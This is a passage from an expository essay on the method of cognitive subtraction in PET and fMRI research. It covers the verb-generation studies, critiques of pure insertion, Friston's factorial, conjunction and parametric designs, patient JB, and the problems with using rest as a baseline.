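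*The cortical localization of the lexicons* (1992) also used baselines closer to the tasks being studied. In the baseline for repeating words, people heard words played backwards and said the same word each time. They spoke and heard sounds about as complex as speech, but had no word to recognise. The backward recordings alone activated the superior temporal gyrus, which contains the auditory cortex, on both sides of the brain. Much of the activity that remained when Petersen and colleagues subtracted scans of people viewing the mark from scans of people hearing nouns may therefore have had little to do with words.

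When people repeat nouns instead of just hearing them, they move their mouths, but they also hear their own voices and have to keep up with the list. Hearing the nouns requires no response, so researchers can't tell whether a person is ignoring the words, saying them silently, or thinking about what they mean. If having to repeat the words makes her listen more carefully, some of the activity attributed to speech in the second subtraction will come from listening.

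Later researchers argued most about the third step. Thinking of a verb is harder than repeating a noun, because the person has to keep from saying the noun, search her memory, settle on one answer and tolerate some uncertainty about whether it is a good one. She also takes longer, which matters because PET sums activity over the whole scan. Suppose a new noun appears every 1.5 seconds, and a region that keeps attention on the task is active from the moment each noun appears until the answer. If repeating takes half a second and finding a verb takes one second, the region is active for a third of the scan in the first task and two thirds in the second. Its contribution to the image doubles, even though it does the same thing in both tasks.

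In *Effects of Competition on Left Prefrontal and Temporal Cortex During Conceptual Comparison*, Susan Thompson-Schill and colleagues explain that someone who sees "rope" and has to say a verb must choose among options such as "tie", "hang", "swing" and "climb", while someone who repeats "rope" does not. Activity in the left prefrontal cortex might come from retrieving knowledge about ropes or from selecting among the verbs that come to mind, because the 1988 subtraction includes both.

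### A sum that always comes out right

Posner and Raichle proposed checking whether the differences between successive steps add up to the total difference. This check cannot fail because, as Sternberg observed, the sum is an algebraic identity and would hold even if the measurements were random numbers.

Suppose the activity at one place in the brain is 50, 53, 54 and 58 during the four tasks. Subtracting each value from the next gives 3, 1 and 4. Under pure insertion, the last value consists of 50 for the resting level, 3 for seeing the noun, 1 for saying a word and 4 for finding the verb. But this region may take no part in finding verbs. The harder task may only make people look at the noun more closely, so that seeing it contributes 7 instead of 3. The last value is then 50 + 7 + 1 + 0, which is also 58. The four images are the same either way, so the researcher would credit the region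 with finding verbs in both cases.

The steps add up to the total because the imaging researcher calculates them all from the same four numbers. Checking the sum can catch errors when the measurements are separate, as when a surveyor measures three stretches of road and then the whole road. If the researcher scanned people again for each subtraction, the steps could fail to add up, but the mismatch would only show that the same task had given different values on two occasions.

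Testing pure insertion requires one more task, in which people think of a verb without saying it. Speaking and finding a verb would then vary independently, so the four-task equation would apply. If pure insertion holds, finding a verb should add as much activity when people speak as when they stay silent. But the experimenter can't check whether a silent person has thought of a verb.

The 1988 study included a partial test of pure insertion, because the researchers ran the tasks with both spoken and printed nouns. If finding a verb is the same process whether the noun is heard or read, it should add the same activity in both versions. The left prefrontal increase did appear in both, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on the kind of input. However, the two increases could both be detectable without being equal. And if finding a verb always made people pay closer attention, the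 extra attention would be present in both versions, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

### What happened with practice

A later experiment from the same laboratory came closer to testing pure insertion for the verb task. In *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, Raichle, Fiez and colleagues scanned people as they gave verbs for a new list of nouns, and again after they had practised on that list. As before, the baseline task was saying the nouns.

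At first the results resembled those of 1988, with activity in the anterior cingulate, the left prefrontal and temporal cortex and the right side of the cerebellum. After less than 15 minutes of practice, activity in these regions had fallen so far that the scans resembled those of simple repetition. A new list of nouns brought the original pattern back. Külpe had warned that an experimenter who tests people before and after practice may be timing different acts under the same name, and the scans showed such a difference. The practised person still said "eat" when she saw "cake", but she had probably learned the answer and no longer needed to search for it. So saying a related verb doesn't always increase left prefrontal activity.

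Practice also raised activity in the cortex in and around the deep groove on each side of the brain, and in part of the visual cortex on the inner surface of the left hemisphere. Since brain activity during the practised task resembled activity during repetition, these regions must have been less active than in repetition when the task was new. People seem to use the cortex around the groove to say a familiar word, and to use it less when they have to find an unfamiliar answer. If so, adding the search for a verb reduced processing that the baseline task relied on, which violates pure insertion in the subtraction that made the method famous.

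The more natural reading of the drop in blood flow is that people have two ways of producing a word and move between them as the task becomes familiar. One could instead save the assumption by counting the drop as part of finding a verb, since that process may include suppressing a habitual response, and suppression may lower blood flow. But the new process would then have changed the old one, which pure insertion rules out.

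### Does subtraction assume what it claims to find?

Van Orden and Paap (1997), in *Functional Neuroimages Fail to Discover Pieces of Mind*, called the logic of subtraction circular. To choose a baseline task, a researcher must already know which mental components the two tasks contain. She then takes the difference between the images as evidence for the component she assumed. Van Orden and Paap argued that subtraction requires a true theory of the tasks from the start. It also requires components that are modular and strictly feed-forward, meaning that each one passes its result on and receives nothing back from later ones. They thought neither condition was likely to hold.

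The feed-forward condition matters because feedback can easily make pure insertion fail. An essay carried by the radio station WVAS (2012) illustrates this with the task of judging whether two words rhyme. To locate the judgement, a researcher might subtract a task in which people only hear the words. But a sound is easier to hear when one expects it, so someone listening for a rhyme may perceive the second word differently. The subtraction would then reflect this change in hearing as well as the judgement.

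In verb generation, processing the noun and retrieving the verb seem to overlap. Butorina, Pavlova and colleagues (2017), in *Simultaneous Processing of Noun Cue and to-be-Produced Verb in Verb Generation Task*, recorded 33 people with magnetoencephalography, which tracks the magnetic fields of active neurons millisecond by millisecond. When a noun had a strongly associated verb, the brain's response to the noun was larger between 250 and 400 milliseconds after it appeared. People were apparently starting to retrieve the verb while still processing the noun.

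The experiment had no repetition task, so it can't show whether people process a noun differently when they only have to say it. It raises another problem, though, because if a strongly associated verb comes to mind automatically, it may do so during repetition too. The baseline would then include some of the process that the researcher wants to isolate, and the subtraction would remove that part.

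The philosopher Adina Roskies is the main defender of subtraction in this dispute. In *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, Roskies (2009) lists Van Orden and Paap's argument among the "extremely deflationary" critiques of imaging. In a later reply to them, she granted that some of their criticisms were justified but maintained that subtraction is falsifiable and can bear on the nature of the mind. On her view, researchers can draw useful conclusions from weaker assumptions than Van Orden and Paap say they need. They can start with a guess at a theory of the tasks and correct it using results from other comparisons.

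The history of the verb task supports part of each argument. Petersen and colleagues theorized that the last step of the task added semantic association, but they did not predict where in the brain this would happen. According to Gabrieli and colleagues, the involvement of the left prefrontal cortex in word meaning came as something of a surprise, which a purely circular method could not have produced. However, while Petersen and colleagues discovered the location, they had supplied the description of the process themselves. The 1988 images would look the same even if "semantic association" were not a single process.

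Thompson-Schill's objection showed that the task theory was at least incomplete. Researchers could test her alternative without inserting a process into the task, by comparing nouns that bring many verbs to mind with nouns that bring one. *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years*, a survey of imaging research on language, reports that studies linked left prefrontal activity to selecting a word from many competitors. It also cites an experiment in which competition between possible verbs activated the anterior cingulate, which Petersen and colleagues had linked to attention.

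Selecting and retrieving can also vary separately. *Language Tasks and the Network Control Role* describes items with many strongly associated answers, which make selection hard and retrieval easy, and items with a single weakly associated answer, which do the reverse. Researchers have not settled which matters more. *Auditory Verb Generation Performance Patterns Dissociate Variants of Primary Progressive Aphasia* reports that, in behavioural studies of healthy people, both affect performance at once. In the paper's own patients, who had a form of dementia that damages language, neither effect remained significant after correction for testing many variables.

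This is roughly what we would expect from Roskies' defence. Researchers began with a wrong or partial description of the task, subtracted anyway, and improved the description. Their progress is evidence against the claim that researchers need a true theory before they can learn anything. But the original subtraction could not have produced the improvement, which came from people who doubted the first interpretation and designed new comparisons.

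The weaker assumptions also have limits. Using several comparisons that all involve meaning is better than using one only if their side effects differ. For example, left prefrontal cortex is also more active when people sort words by meaning than when they judge something superficial about them, and sorting words into two groups doesn't require a choice among many verbs. The common factor across the comparisons could well be meaning, but it could also be difficulty if the task involving meaning was harder every time. Thompson-Schill would add that even a sorting task makes people select the relevant part of what they know.

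Some results from the verb task were less stable. *Noun and verb retrieval by normal subjects* (1996) notes that studies of word retrieval had all found activity in the left frontal lobe, but in the left temporal lobe some had found an increase, some a decrease and some no change. It then compares retrieval with several baseline tasks. Van Orden and Paap complained that such research had failed to give general and reliable results, which seems fair for the temporal lobe but too harsh for the frontal lobe.

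### Whether a location says anything about how the mind works

The psychologist Mike Page doubts that knowing exactly where in the brain people retrieve verbs would help, even if the subtraction worked perfectly. In *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* (2006), he argues that a cognitive psychologist wants to know "how the mind works, not where the brain works". Most psychological theories don't mention places in the brain, so researchers can't use an image to decide between them. He remarks that experimenters could also record everybody's body temperature, but they normally measure only what the competing theories make predictions about.

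Page, writing mainly about fMRI, disputed the claim that two conditions must involve different functions if they produce different patterns of activity. He pointed out that high and low tones activate different patches of the auditory cortex, but nobody concludes that the brain detects them by two different kinds of process. More generally, any two stimuli that a person can tell apart must affect her brain differently, and a sufficiently sensitive scanner would find the difference. *Images are not the evidence in neuroimaging* (2010) makes a related argument that, because the brain is so densely connected, a statistically significant difference between two tasks is poor evidence of what a region does, and that researchers should treat it as a sign of where to analyse the data further.

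Page also points out that activity may accompany a task without contributing to it. Psychologists disagree about whether reading the numeral 7 aloud requires thinking of the quantity seven. Activity in a region that represents quantity would not settle this, because the idea of seven might come to mind without being needed. Similarly, if repeating "cake" activated a region for meaning, this would not refute the theory that people can repeat words without understanding them.

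Page's doubts have some force for the left prefrontal cortex. Neither the retrieval theory nor the selection theory required its process to happen there. *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years* links the same left frontal areas to holding meanings in mind, selecting words and suppressing responses, so a researcher who sees them active in a new task can't tell which of these processes is responsible. But the two theories predict which nouns should make the region more active, and that prediction doesn't depend on where the region is. Page would reply that such theories should also predict reaction times, which are much cheaper to collect.

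Roskies took the opposite view in her 2009 paper, which answers a similar challenge from the psychologist Max Coltheart. Coltheart had asked for a case in which researchers learned something about the mind from imaging. Roskies argues that his terms were unfair and that researchers have already met the challenge on fairer ones. In her account, how much psychologists can learn from imaging depends on how closely psychological functions correspond to brain structures. If each region served many functions and each function used many regions, Page would be largely right.

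The 1988 study is a good case for comparing the two views, because Petersen and colleagues used the locations of brain activity to argue about how people read, and Geschwind's sequence of areas made a prediction that they could test with the scanner. Heard words activated the area where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet, which they thought encodes the sounds of words. Printed words did not, even when people read them aloud. The researchers concluded that a reader can get from print to speech without using this sound code, and that the brain has several parallel routes between the forms, sounds and meanings of words.

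The conclusion also assumes that readers would use the same area for the sound of a printed word as for the sound of a spoken one, and that a region with no detectable increase took no part in the task. Page rejects the second assumption, since two conditions can differ in a function without any difference that the scanner detects. His worry seems justified. *The cortical localization of the lexicons* compared reading aloud with its closer baseline and found an increase in the left temporal lobe. The paper attributes this increase to recognising written words, so it doesn't show that readers need the sound code, but it does show that whether an area appears can depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

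## Friston's object-naming experiment and the designs meant to replace subtraction

A closer baseline task removes unwanted processes from a subtraction, but not the effect that the new process has on the old ones. Karl Friston and colleagues made this the main argument of *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*. They proposed measuring the effect with a factorial design instead of assuming it is zero, and they tried this in a picture-naming experiment.

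### The extra term in the difference

In *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function*, Friston and Price (2001) restate the argument that a task with an added component contains the old components, the new one, and the integration of the new with the old. Someone who names a picture of a cup has to recognise the cup and retrieve a word, but what she recognises also has to determine which word she retrieves. Subtraction attributes this integration to the component the researcher added.

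An equation shows where the integration goes. Let *object* be 1 if the picture shows a recognisable object and 0 if it shows a meaningless shape. Let *naming* be 1 if the person has to name what she sees and 0 if she just says "yes". Then the activity at one place in the brain is

activity = b0 + b1 × object + b2 × naming + b3 × object × naming

The last term counts only when both variables are 1, so b3 is the interaction. The possible subtractions give

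- objects − shapes, saying "yes" to both: b1
- objects − shapes, naming both: b1 + b3
- naming − saying "yes", with objects: b2 + b3

As with adding and translating, the two subtractions for object recognition agree only if b3 is zero.

The equation is a general linear model, which expresses a measurement as a weighted sum of explanatory variables. Shulman and Rothman write that such models replaced cognitive subtraction because they gave researchers a valid way to judge how certain a result was, and that critics then faulted the models for assuming that the brain works linearly. But a linear model only has to be a sum of its terms, and one of those terms can be an interaction. A researcher who leaves out b3 makes the same assumption as Donders, but can test it by including b3.

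### Naming objects and saying "yes"

The experimenters scanned six people with PET, 12 times each. The people saw coloured objects or coloured shapes that didn't depict anything, and did one of two things:

| | Saying "yes" | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shape | Says "yes" | Names the colour |
| Coloured object | Says "yes" | Names the object |

The design assumes that people recognise a familiar object even when they only have to say "yes" to it, so each column contains a subtraction for object recognition. Naming is supposed to add phonological retrieval (finding the sound of a word).

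Part of the left inferotemporal cortex, on the lower side of the temporal lobe, responded more to objects than to shapes only when people had to name what they saw. The researchers might have called it an object-recognition area if they had run only the naming tasks, but they would have found no sign of that role if they had run only the "yes" tasks. They concluded that the area helps to retrieve an object's name, although phonological retrieval alone does not activate it.

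The published map is weak evidence for the interaction's exact location. Friston and Price show every voxel that passed a threshold of p < 0.05, with no correction for the number of voxels tested. Even if there were no interaction anywhere, about one voxel in twenty would pass by chance, or 2,500 out of 50,000. Neighbouring voxels tend to have similar values, so chance results can form clumps that look like brain regions. *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging* (Bennett, Wolford and Miller, 2009) calls this a "staggering multiple testing problem" and recommends methods that limit the number of false results. The problem is smaller if researchers choose a region before they look at the data, because they need far fewer tests. Researchers can also use a map with a lenient threshold to illustrate a result whose peak passes a stricter test.

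Six people are also a small sample, however many times the experimenters scan each of them. Two years after the experiment, Friston's review *Imaging neuroscience* (1998) listed likely developments in imaging statistics, including models that generalise from the people in a study to the wider population.

### Other readings of the interaction

Even if the interaction is real, it could have come from a fall in activity when people named colours. Moessnang describes the result partly in this way in *Experimental design*, a set of teaching slides for users of the imaging software SPM, writing that naming lowered activity in the inferotemporal cortex when there was no object to recognise. Two sets of invented values show why this matters.

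| | "Yes" to shape | "Yes" to object | Naming colour | Naming object | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming raises the response to objects | 60 | 60 | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| Naming lowers the response to shapes | 60 | 60 | 56 | 60 | 4 |

In the top row, the area is more active when people name an object than when they say "yes" to it. In the bottom row, it is no more active when they name the object. An area that analyses shapes might produce this second pattern by becoming less active when people name a colour, because they can then ignore the shape. Pure insertion fails in both rows, because naming changes how the area responds to pictures, but only the top row suggests that the area helps to retrieve the names of objects. The real data may well contain both patterns.

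Naming also means something different in the two rows of the experiment. A person naming colours chooses from a handful of words, rather than the thousands available for objects. Naming an object also requires more precise recognition. A person can say "yes" to a picture of a fox without working out whether it is a fox or a dog, but has to work that out to name it. The inferotemporal area might therefore be involved only in recognition, and be more active because naming requires finer distinctions. On this reading, naming has still changed recognition, but the area has no direct role in finding words.

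The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against pure insertion than for any particular account of what the area does. To draw a conclusion about the area's function, the researchers needed a theory of their four tasks, just as Petersen and colleagues did. That theory included the assumption that naming a colour and naming an object involve the same kind of phonological retrieval. Even when a factorial design shows that the effects of two factors aren't additive, the factors may be mislabelled.

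The choice of scale is less of a problem here. The brain responds differently to objects and shapes when people name them but not when they say "yes", and no order-preserving change of scale can make a zero difference equal to a positive one. A blood response that flattens out, like the one Bao and colleagues found, can't create this pattern either. The argument would be weaker if objects had a small effect in the "yes" tasks and the scanner missed it.

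The 1996 paper also recommends the main effect as the best measure of what a component does independently of other components. A main effect is the average effect of one factor over the levels of the other. For objects it equals b1 + b3/2, so it includes half of the interaction. In the top row of the invented values, seeing an object instead of a shape changes activity by 0 when people say "yes" and by 4 when they name what they see. The main effect is 2, which is not the effect in either task. If the researchers added a third response, such as pressing a button, and seeing an object made no difference in that task, the average would fall to 1.3. A main effect is useful when the effect is similar across tasks, but when the interaction is large, it depends on which tasks the researchers included.

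### Is there an area for words?

Friston (1998) used an imaginary experiment to show how the same problem could lead researchers to mislabel a brain area. Suppose that part of the visual cortex is more active when people see words than when they see strings of made-up letters. A researcher might call it a word-form area. But people may silently retrieve a word's sound when they see the word, and the brain areas that do this may strengthen the visual cortex's response to any string of letters. In that case, the visual area would not itself be especially sensitive to words.

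To distinguish the two explanations, Friston suggests varying whether people see a string of letters or a single character, and separately varying whether they retrieve its sound. He also suggests using magnetic stimulation to inhibit the areas that process sound. If the visual area then responded equally to words and other letter strings, it would still be a necessary part of the system for reading words, but "word-form area" would be a misleading name for it.

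The factorial version would be hard to run, because skilled readers may retrieve the sound of a word even when the experimenter doesn't want them to. The stimulation experiment avoids this difficulty because it acts on the supposed source of the effect and doesn't rely on people following an instruction.

Friston says that one could also explain the interaction by positing a separate psychological component that integrates sound with visual analysis. What looked like an interaction would then be that component's ordinary activity. Friston and Price make the same point about their own argument. Researchers can't tell from the images whether naming changed recognition or the combined task added a process, so they have to choose using a theory of the task or a further experiment.

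Friston and Price favour the view that processes change one another because of how the brain is wired. Areas that receive signals from the eyes pass them forward to higher areas, but the higher areas send many connections back, and these can alter how the lower areas respond. They describe recordings by Sugase and colleagues from the temporal cortex of monkeys, in which single neurons first distinguished broad categories, such as monkey faces, human faces and shapes. Information about a face's identity or expression appeared on average about 50 milliseconds later. This delay would give higher areas time to send signals back. If they did, the same neurons would contribute to different processes at different moments, and pure insertion would be unlikely to hold for most tasks. But the delay doesn't prove that feedback was responsible, since processing fine details within the area might also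 take longer.

Researchers have looked for the source of such an influence by analysing psychophysiological interactions, in which one of the two factors is activity in another part of the brain. In an fMRI experiment that Friston describes, people watched moving dots. In some periods they had to look out for changes in speed, although the speed never changed. The researchers measured how steeply activity elsewhere in the brain rose with activity in the early visual areas. Near V5, an area that responds to motion, it rose more steeply when people were attending to speed.

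A natural interpretation is that attention strengthens the signals that reach V5 from the early visual areas. Friston notes that an equally valid interpretation is that these signals determine how much attention affects V5. The interaction term is a product, so it doesn't show which factor acts on the other. The analysis can suggest where an influence comes from, but a third area that affects both V5 and the early visual areas could produce the same slopes.

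### Conjunction designs

A factorial design doesn't make it easier to find a baseline task that contains everything except the process of interest. In *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, Price, Moore and Friston (1997) treat this as a separate problem and propose conjunction analysis to solve it. The researcher uses at least two pairs of tasks, each made up of an activation task and its baseline. The tasks in a pair can differ in several ways, as long as the process of interest is the only difference that all the pairs share. The researcher then looks for areas that are more active in the activation task than in its baseline in every pair.

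*Cognitive Conjunction* (Price and Friston, 1997) used this design to study phonological retrieval. Whether people named words, objects, letters or colours, activity increased along the midline of the cerebellum and, on the left side of the brain, in the thalamus, frontal operculum and posterior basal temporal lobe.

Write *x* for whatever else differs between the tasks in a pair, and *i* for the interaction between naming and the old processes. The differences are then

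- pair 1: naming + *x*1 + *i*1
- pair 2: naming + *x*2 + *i*2

If *x*1 affects one area and *x*2 another, neither area appears in both pairs, so the researcher can ignore both areas. Each baseline can therefore be imperfect.

Price and Friston also claim that conjunction does not depend on pure insertion. This is true for interactions that occur in only one pair, but a side effect that occurs in every pair, as with the spoken and printed versions of the verb task, will still be credited to the process of interest. Price, Moore and Friston make the more cautious claim that a factorial design solves the problem of interactions, while conjunction solves the problem of baselines.

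Conjunction can also go wrong when one area serves several processes. An area that helps both to recognise objects and to distinguish colours might be more active in one pair of tasks because of the first process and in the other because of the second, and so pass the test without having anything to do with naming. A conjunction of object and colour naming will also leave out any area needed to name objects but not colours, because the method finds only what the naming tasks have in common.

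The conjunction result seems to conflict with the earlier experiment. In 1996, phonological retrieval alone, as measured by the colour-naming task, did not activate the left inferotemporal area. In 1997, naming colours activated the left posterior basal temporal lobe, as did naming objects. Both labels refer to the lower part of the temporal lobe. They may refer to neighbouring areas that behave differently, or the two studies may have compared colour naming with different baselines. If neither is true, at least one of the two conclusions about colour naming is wrong.

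Some researchers instead use overlapping activity to discover that two tasks have something in common. Jones and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Wicker and colleagues, in which people smelled disgusting or pleasant scents and, in another scan, watched videos of other people smelling them. Part of the anterior insula was more active for disgust than for pleasure in both cases. Researchers took this as evidence that the brain processes one's own disgust and the sight of someone else's in a common way. *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?* explains that inferring a shared function from a shared area requires each structure to correspond to one function. If the insula also responds to anything unpleasant or surprising, the overlap is much less informative.

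### Parametric designs

In a parametric design, people do the same task throughout while the researcher varies one feature of it in several steps, as Sternberg did when he lengthened the list of digits people had to remember. No process has to appear or disappear, so the researcher doesn't need to assume pure insertion. According to Moessnang, the researcher still has to assume that the process doesn't change in kind from one step to the next. If people remember two digits by picturing them and eight by repeating them silently, a graph of activity against the number of digits will combine measurements of two different processes.

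She also has to assume that changing the feature doesn't affect other processes. Friston describes a PET study in which people saw words at a fixed rate, each for between 150 and 750 milliseconds. Activity in the visual cortex outside the primary visual area rose as the words stayed on the screen for longer, but it rose less steeply at longer durations. A model for such a curve has the form

activity = b0 + b1 × duration + b2 × duration²

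with a negative value for b2.

The curve has at least three possible explanations. Neurons may respond less and less to a word that stays in view. Blood flow may have stopped keeping up with neural activity. Or people may pay more attention to words that are hard to catch, which would raise the response at short durations. There is some evidence for the attention explanation, because the anterior cingulate, which Petersen and colleagues had linked to attention, was most active at the shortest duration. If attention is responsible, the researchers varied attention as well as duration when they meant to vary only duration.

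Friston proposed to settle the matter with event-related fMRI, which measures the response to single words. PET measures activity over a whole scan, so the participant knows what kind of word to expect and can adjust her attention in advance. She can't do this if short and long presentations come one at a time in an unpredictable order.

Researchers can also combine a parametric factor with a choice of tasks. In another PET study that Friston describes, people heard a letter and either repeated it or produced a word that began with it, at various rates. In part of the posterior temporal cortex, activity rose with the rate when people repeated letters and fell with the rate when they produced words. If a laboratory had subtracted repetition from word production at a single rate, a faster rate would have given a smaller increase or a larger decrease. Because the two effects go in opposite directions,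 the interaction does not depend on the units. Friston considers the fall a true deactivation, meaning that producing each word reduced the area's activity.

Response mode can have a similar effect. In *Mapping Neural Interactivity onto Regional Activity*, Jennings, McIntosh, Kapur and their colleagues found that the pattern of brain activity for a word-meaning task differed according to how people gave their answers. Subtraction is supposed to cancel out the response, because people respond in the same way in both tasks. But if the response changes the brain activity produced by thinking about meaning, two laboratories can each match their tasks perfectly and still produce different maps of meaning, because one asked people to speak and the other asked them to press a button.

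### Patient JB

These results come from adding processes to tasks. Brain damage can instead remove a process, so researchers can test whether the others continue as before. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* (Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues, 2017) defends subtraction with evidence from one such patient. Richard Frackowiak co-wrote both this paper and the 1996 critique.

JB was a secretary who had a tumour removed from the left side of her brain in 1959, when she was 24. The operation damaged the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and at first she had severe difficulty using language. She recovered well, except that she could repeat only about three digits or two or three words in order. Psychologists explained this with a theory of memory for speech called the phonological loop, in which a store briefly holds the sounds of words and a rehearsal process refreshes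 them, as when someone silently repeats a telephone number. On this account, JB had lost the store but could still rehearse.

The researchers used PET to see whether JB's rehearsal system was working normally. A new letter appeared on a screen every second, and she raised a finger if its name rhymed with "B". In the baseline task, she compared the shapes of unfamiliar characters based on the Korean alphabet. She did each task six times. The rhyming task uses rehearsal but relies little on the store, so she could do it despite her poor memory. She got 77 per cent right overall and 90 per cent in the last two blocks, while healthy people averaged 98 per cent.

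The largest increase in JB's brain was in the left inferior frontal gyrus, around Broca's area, which researchers associate with rehearsal. Younger healthy people had used the same area in an earlier study. The damaged region showed no activity. Paulesu and colleagues conclude that Broca's area can work without input from the store, and that the logic of subtraction holds "at least in the domain of phonological short-term memory".

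JB also used areas on the right side of the brain that mirror Broca's area and the damaged region, but the younger people had not shown this as a group. Her brain might have reorganised in the 40 or so years after the operation, in which case removing the store would have changed the rest of the system. To check this, the researchers used fMRI to scan 14 healthy people with an average age of 60. As a group they showed no significant activity on the right, but individually, seven used the right-hand counterpart of Broca's area, six used the right temporo-parietal area, and five of these people used both. JB's activity on the right is therefore not necessarily a result of the damage, although this kind of comparison can't rule that out.

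The damaged area was larger than the supposed store, which strengthens this defence of subtraction because the rest of the system still looked normal. But the researchers compared where activity increased, and pure insertion also requires it to increase by the same amount. They could hardly have tested this with one patient and a control group from another study. They also chose a task that depends little on the store. If store and rehearsal influence each other, the influence should be greatest when people have to remember a long list, which JB couldn't do. The PET result is also itself a subtraction, and it assumes that adding letters and rhymes to a shape-matching task does not change how people match and respond. Any resulting error should be similar in JB and the controls, so it may not affect the comparison much.

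The case is also compatible with most of Friston and Price's theory. They predicted that damage to one area would change responses in others, but only during tasks in which those other areas depend on the damaged one. A normal response in Broca's area during a rhyming task does not contradict that prediction. It does count against the stronger view that every part of the phonological loop depends on every other part. Paulesu and colleagues set out to reject that view, but they accept that tasks involving meaning or the control of other processes may give different results.

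### Subtraction in current practice

Researchers still use subtraction, and those who teach experimental design present it as a starting point. In their guide to a portable method of measuring blood oxygen, Jones and colleagues write that a difference between two well-matched conditions gives "some confidence" about what an active area does. They advise researchers to try several control conditions, and they then introduce designs that look for interactions or overlaps. Moessnang more bluntly calls pure insertion unrealistic for brain processes, but her slides also begin with subtraction and explain how to do it well.

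*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* uses "pure insertion" to mean that two conditions differ only in the process of interest. This definition combines the theory of the task with the assumption that adding a process leaves the others unchanged. A better-matched control condition can help correct the theory, but no control condition can guarantee that the assumption holds.

*Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* points out that researchers who use the newer factorial or parametric designs still subtract the average signal in one condition from the average in another. An interaction needs more data than a simple subtraction to reach the same precision because it combines the random errors of four averages instead of two. If each average has an independent error of the same size, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.4 times that of a single difference.

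Subtraction has another drawback when researchers compare people instead of tasks. *Task-General Efficiency of Evidence Accumulation as a Computationally Defined Neurocognitive Trait* discusses go/no-go tasks, in which people respond to most signals and hold back for a few, much as in Donders' *c* task. Researchers used the diffusion model to estimate how efficiently each person gathered evidence. Efficiency on trials that required a response correlated at 0.73 with efficiency on trials that required holding back. Most of the variation in efficiency between people was therefore common to both kinds of trial, and subtraction removes this shared variation.

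What remains may be largely noise. Suppose that each measure has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. If the two measures vary equally and have a correlation of 0.73, the reliability of their difference is

(0.80 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.26

so about three quarters of the variation in the difference is error. A subtraction can thus give a good estimate of the average effect and still be nearly useless for saying who has a larger one. The alternative measure was not a strong predictor either: in a large sample, general efficiency had a correlation of only 0.18 with self-regulation.

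Most of the practical advice concerns the choice of control condition. Moessnang considers two ways to find the areas that recognise a famous face. The first compares naming the Queen with naming a hamburger, but the pictures differ in too many ways. The second uses the same portrait for both tasks and asks for the person's name, then her gender. However, people may recognise the Queen in both tasks, so the subtraction could remove the process of interest, and one question may be harder than the other. Each comparison tests a slightly different aspect of face processing. For doctors who map a patient's language areas, *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* advises a control task that shares the non-language processes of the language task, such as a decision about tones, instead of a period of rest.

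## Rest as the baseline task

Researchers and hospitals often use rest as a baseline because it is easy to run and seems to provide a natural zero. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* (Jun and Yoo, 2018) describes it as the baseline of most brain-imaging experiments. With any other baseline, the researcher has to work out which processes the baseline task contains. Someone lying still with her eyes closed seems to be doing no task, so subtracting activity at rest from activity during a task should leave the activity from every process the task requires.

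But she may be thinking about last night's dinner, and she will probably stop when the task begins. The subtraction then gives

task − rest = what the task adds − what the task switches off

If a task adds 6 units of activity to a region but also stops resting processes that contributed 6, the region does not appear on the activation map. If the resting processes contributed 8, the region appears less active than at rest, even though the task uses it. Pure insertion fails in both cases because the task stops some of the baseline's processes.

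### Thinking at rest

Binder, Frost and colleagues, in *Conceptual Processing during the Conscious Resting State* (1999), first asked 14 people lying in a mock scanner whether their minds had wandered. People reported thoughts unrelated to the task 63 per cent of the time after a short rest, and 11 per cent of the time after listening to tones. The tone task was easy, but people had to listen constantly and keep count.

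The experimenters then used fMRI to scan 30 people at rest and during three tasks:

- tones: respond when a sequence contains two high tones
- animals: hear an animal's name, and respond if the animal lives in the United States and people use it (a cow, for example)
- syllables: hear three nonsense syllables, and respond if they include both a "b" and a "d"

If people at rest are recalling facts and making plans, the same regions should be active during the animal task but not during the tone task. Several regions, mostly on the left, were more active at rest than during the tone task. They included the angular gyrus, the posterior cingulate cortex, the upper part of the prefrontal cortex and the parahippocampal gyrus. Almost none of them differed in activity between rest and the animal task. A laboratory that subtracted rest from the animal task would therefore conclude that these regions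 play no special part in word meaning, while one that subtracted the tone task would conclude the opposite.

The regions were also more active for animals than for tones, but this adds little, because it nearly follows from the other two results by arithmetic:

animals − tones = (rest − tones) − (rest − animals)

The syllable task provides better evidence because, like the animal task, it uses speech sounds, and people did about equally well on both. When Binder and colleagues subtracted activity during the syllable task from activity during the animal task, they found the same four left-hemisphere regions as in the comparison of rest with tones, each centred less than a centimetre from its centre in that comparison. This overlap would be unlikely if the resting brain were idle.

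A 1997 analysis by Gordon Shulman and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this account. The same regions were less active when people thought of a verb for a noun than when they passively looked at a screen, although finding a verb surely requires some knowledge of meaning. Binder and colleagues reply that finding a single word may use these regions less than free thought does. This is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because they could explain any drop in activity during a task about meaning in the same way. They also point out that other studies of language tasks found no such drop.

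Rest may even involve processes that none of the tasks share. A region low in the middle of the frontal lobe was more active at rest than during the tone task, but no more active during the animal task than during the tone task. Binder and colleagues suggest that this region helps start a train of thought when nothing outside prompts one.

### The same task on different baselines

*Task-Induced Deactivation and the "Resting" State* (Binder, 2011), a personal history of this work, traces the puzzle to early language studies that used rest as a baseline and got conflicting results. One, by Wise and colleagues in 1991, compared rest with hearing nonsense speech, judging pairs of nouns, and judging pairs of verbs and nouns. All three subtractions showed the same auditory areas, as if understanding words required nothing more than hearing them. Resting thought could have hidden the areas for meaning.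 People who only had to listen to nonsense were also free to let their minds wander, so that condition may have involved much the same thoughts as rest.

Newman, Twieg and Carpenter (2001), in *Baseline conditions and subtractive logic in neuroimaging*, kept the experimental task fixed and varied the baseline. Eight people distinguished speech sounds, and the researchers compared this task with rest, monitoring tones and passive listening. The experimental task contributes the same activity to all three subtractions, so any difference between the maps, apart from noise, must come from the baselines. Newman and colleagues suggest that such differences may explain part of the disagreement between laboratories.

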